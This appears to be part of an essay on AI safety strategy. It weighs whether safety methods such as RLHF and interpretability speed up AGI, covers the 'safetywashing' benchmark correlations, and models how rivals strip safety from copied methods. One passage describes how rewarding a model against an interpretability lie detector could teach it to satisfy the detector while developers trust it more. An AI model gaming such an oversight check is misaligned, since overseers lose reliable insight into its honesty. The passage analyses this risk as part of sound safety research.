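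Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that such an increase might bring AGI forward by a week or two. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money did three to five times as much harm as other AI investment, because more of it went directly into building AGI. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 brought AGI forward by a few days.

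Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney. He believed Microsoft had trained it with the best available alternative to RLHF, and called the result economically unviable. This example counts against Christiano's claim that imitating good examples works nearly as well as RLHF, but it depends on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney.

Another commenter thought the usual defence of RLHF defeats itself, because the safety researchers either achieved nothing, if others would have developed it anyway, or sped up the race. Christiano thought others would have developed it, and named John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT. But he replied that doing something sooner or differently still matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He wanted the basic method to exist so that researchers could find out where it fails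 and work on the harder problems beyond it. He also thought that withholding it would have hidden the real abilities of language models for longer and made the eventual surprise bigger.

All the figures in this exchange are guesses, and none is very large. But the two men disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed even after the product existed, so nobody in 2017 could have chosen the size of RLHF's effect on the race.

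### Interpretability as a source of capability

Interpretability could produce a similar surprise. Soares supports the field and considers it some of the best safety research that many people can do in small steps. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guessed that it was not yet close to yielding insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expected that if it succeeded enough to matter, researchers would find major capability improvements before they learned how to make AI safe. He thought they would need to start working privately before that point. Olah had hoped for capability gains from interpretability, provided that deliberate design could beat trial and error.

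For example, researchers at Anthropic studied "induction heads", parts of a language model that notice a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, that work helped to inspire two new network designs, H3 and Hyena. A Transformer relates every word in a text to every other, which takes computing power that grows with the square of the text's length. H3 replaces most of that process with one that needs much less additional computing power as the text grows, so it can handle longer texts. Its inventors used the research on induction heads to work out what the replacement had to do.

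The case study concludes that these designs probably won't bring AGI forward much. One commenter knew of several other capability papers that credited interpretability, but none that had improved the best models. The commenter added that few ideas of any kind last, so this is weak evidence about the next one, which might matter a lot. Christopher Potts of Stanford University is more positive, and in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* he counts better designs like H3 among the improvements that interpretability has already brought.

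Such attempts may become more common as models grow. A commenter on Soares's post noted that most progress had come from changing designs and seeing what worked. Each try costs more with a larger model, so developers may start looking for ideas they can use to choose which changes to try.

Another commenter wanted interpretability researchers to concentrate on narrow questions, such as what a model values. The commenter argued that general knowledge about neural networks will mostly help capabilities, because improving them is easier than alignment and employs more people. Others replied that broad research may reveal problems that narrow research would miss, since narrow research addresses the ones people already know about. They also argued that if capabilities are easy to improve, another way to improve them adds little, whereas a first workable approach to alignment could be worth a great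 deal.

Researchers have also begun to use interpretability during training. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), a team working with Anthropic identified patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as flattery. They artificially strengthened a trait's pattern while training the model on data that would normally teach it that trait. Because the pattern was already present, training pushed the model less toward the trait, and the model lost little or no general ability. The method limits unwanted traits, but it doesn't make the model much more capable.

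Other uses in training could damage the safety they depend on. Suppose developers build a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity to judge whether it believes what it says, then reward the model for appearing truthful. A commenter on Christiano's post expected such a model to score better on the detector than a copy trained only to give the same answers. The difference would come from learning to satisfy the detector, so the detector would become less reliable while developers trusted it more.

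### Testing whether a method adds safety

To aim for a capability gain with safety attached, researchers also need to distinguish safety from capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks make that distinction. They scored 26 chat models on capability using 12 benchmarks, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and they treated anything below 40% as low. On average, capability benchmarks had a correlation of 67.5% with each other.

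| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
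| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

On every test, a higher score means a safer model, so the negative figures mean that more capable models scored worse on safety. About half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured general capability. The MT-Bench result is the most awkward for RLHF, because MT-Bench measures roughly what made InstructGPT look so successful.

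The choice of measure can matter even within one subject. Suppose one model assigns 90% confidence to each answer and is right 90% of the time, while another assigns 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a better Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, because it is right more often. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had only 20.1%.

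A company can therefore train a larger model, report a better score on a safety benchmark and present it as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. The safety-capabilities ratio doesn't prevent this if the safety score actually measures capability. A fairer test would compare a model trained with the new method to an ordinary model of equal capability.

The correlations describe differences between models, so they can't predict what one new method would do. The study also predates reasoning models, and it didn't cover transparency, which had no well-established benchmarks. That is a serious gap here, since one of the main supposed benefits of a safer method is that it's easier to understand. Ren and colleagues also call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for research, a much broader claim than their correlations can support.

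### Copying the gain without the safety

Even a method that clearly adds safety may lose that safety when rivals copy it. In the earlier example, a method with a gain of 5 and an alignment tax of 2 left its user 2.5 times better off. If a rival can take the whole gain and leave out the safety, the rival is five times better off. The gain then no longer offsets the careful developer's tax, and that developer is back to having half the rival's effective computing power.

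What matters is how much of the gain depends on the safety. Let p be the part that a developer gets only by keeping the safety features, and q the part that anyone can take without them, so that g = p × q. The safe version is then worth p × q / t, and the stripped version is worth q. Dividing one by the other leaves p / t. After everyone has copied the method, developers will keep the safety only if:

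**p > t × s**

This is the old lower limit, but now only the attached part of the gain counts towards it. Two invented methods, each with a total gain of 5 and a tax of 2, show the difference:

| | Mostly detachable | Mostly attached |
|---|---|---|
| Attached part, p | 1.25 | 4 |
| Detachable part, q | 4 | 1.25 |
| Safe version against the old method | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| Stripped version against the old method | 4x | 1.25x |
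| Safe version against the stripped version | 0.63x | 2x |

The two methods look the same to their first users, but with a switching cost of 1.5, developers would abandon the safety in the first and keep it in the second. The second method also gives reckless developers a much smaller capability gain.

H3 is close to an extreme case of a detachable gain. Its designers took an idea from interpretability, but the resulting network was no easier to understand. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with and without extra safeguards, show how easily a developer can remove safety that it has added at the end. RLHF is a mixture, because a developer can't separate the benefit of instruction-following from the behavior itself, but can easily leave out the training to refuse harmful instructions.

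A capability gain is most likely to stay attached to safety where customers pay for the safety property itself. Amodei points out that the law requires explanations for some decisions, which keeps opaque AI out of those uses. Interpretability would open that market, and a rival who left it out would lose those customers. He also notes that AI can predict patterns in DNA and proteins without giving biologists any insight into them, so explanations would be worth money there too. But these are particular markets, and a company that only wants faster AI research may not care why its model's suggestions work.

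Some alignment research may produce capability gains that are, almost by nature, separable from the safety. One commenter on Soares's post imagined researchers studying how an AI could keep its values while repeatedly improving itself. They might experiment safely in a small closed environment, but anything they learned about self-improvement would also work for developers who didn't care about the values.

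Researchers could also discourage copying by working on methods so different from the dominant ones that improvements to the new methods don't carry over. A commenter on the H3 case proposed this for spectral methods, an older and more mathematical family of techniques that includes the one Google first used to rank web pages. The commenter already preferred them to neural networks for some problems in cryptography, but didn't know how to build many-layered models with them. Someone replied that this was like building a very safe campfire next to somebody else's enormous bonfire. Such a method also can't use the improvements that labs make to neural networks.

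### Secrecy and staged release

Researchers who can't make the safety inseparable from the capability gain may try to control who gets the method. Soares suggested a network of people from different organisations who share their findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. A commenter proposed adding confidentiality agreements, lists of trusted people and a forum outside the public internet. Anthropic has said that it considers no area of research automatically safe to publish and weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI.

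Secrecy hinders a field that makes tools. Another commenter compared interpretability to the software libraries used to build neural networks, which improved because thousands of people used them, complained and fixed small faults. This commenter would accept AI arriving six months earlier if it meant that everyone could easily look inside their models and did so. Someone else worried that if cautious researchers stop publishing, the people who expect no trouble will build the fastest-improving systems.

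A narrower rule seems more workable. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) argued for holding back a result only when there is a specific reason to think it would advance capabilities, as physicists once did with some work on nuclear fission. But the reason may not be apparent in time. The researchers who described induction heads would have had to guess that somebody would use them to design a new network.

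Kosoy is stricter still, and refuses to discuss practical versions of infra-Bayesianism in public. The person who raised the subject replied that their conversation could go no further, and outsiders can't tell how much of any capability gain could be separated from the safety.

Secrecy also can't last if the aim is for everyone to adopt the method. If followers improve tenfold a year, keeping a fivefold gain secret gives one developer a lead of only about eight months, before subtracting the safety tax. A staged release is a compromise in which the inventors first measure the gain on small models, then let a few trusted labs try the method on larger ones, and publish only if the results stay within the target range. They can stop after any stage, but they can't take the idea back once a lab has it.

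Small tests may also mislead researchers. RLHF reached the public in stages over five years, and ChatGPT would have been hard to predict from the 2017 prototype. The Transformer's advantage over an older design grew about fourfold between the two training sizes that Epoch AI compared, so a lab that tested only the smaller size would have badly underestimated the advantage at the larger one.

### The odds of landing inside the range

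Suppose, using invented numbers, that the acceptable range is 3 to 10 and researchers aim for the middle. Since gains multiply, the middle is the geometric mean, about 5.5. Assume that the actual gain follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 5.5, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A typical error of a factor of 3 then means that about two thirds of results fall between a third of the target and three times the target.

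| Typical error | Below 3, ignored | From 3 to 10 | Above 10, too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 19% | 61% | 19% |
| Factor of 3 | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| Factor of 10 | 40% | 21% | 40% |

The histories of RLHF and the Transformer suggest that a factor of 2 is optimistic, at least for a new kind of method. The gain from a small change to an existing method is easier to predict, but less likely to reach 3.

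The danger is greater than the last column shows, because developers ignore methods that fall short. If safety researchers keep trying methods until labs adopt one, only the last two columns matter. The chance that the first method adopted is above the upper limit is then 41% with a typical error of a factor of 3, and 66% with a factor of 10.

Researchers should probably aim low, because a gain that is too large does far more harm than one that is too small. If the error stays at a factor of 3, lowering the target from 5.5 to 3 cuts the chance of exceeding 10 from 29% to 14%. The chance of landing inside the range falls only from 42% to 36%, though half of all attempts would then be too weak for anyone to adopt. Measuring the gain before release helps more, because the inventors can withhold a method that turns out too strong. This works only if the measurement holds at full scale and nobody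 else finds the same method.

The calculation is optimistic. It treats the gain as one number, although RLHF's gain varied widely depending on the measure. It assumes that the safety stays attached and that other researchers don't combine the method with improvements of their own. It also treats both limits as known and fixed. If the upper limit fell from 10 to 5 as AI took over more of the research, researchers with a typical error of only a factor of 2 would land inside the range just 29% of the time, even if they adjusted their target perfectly.
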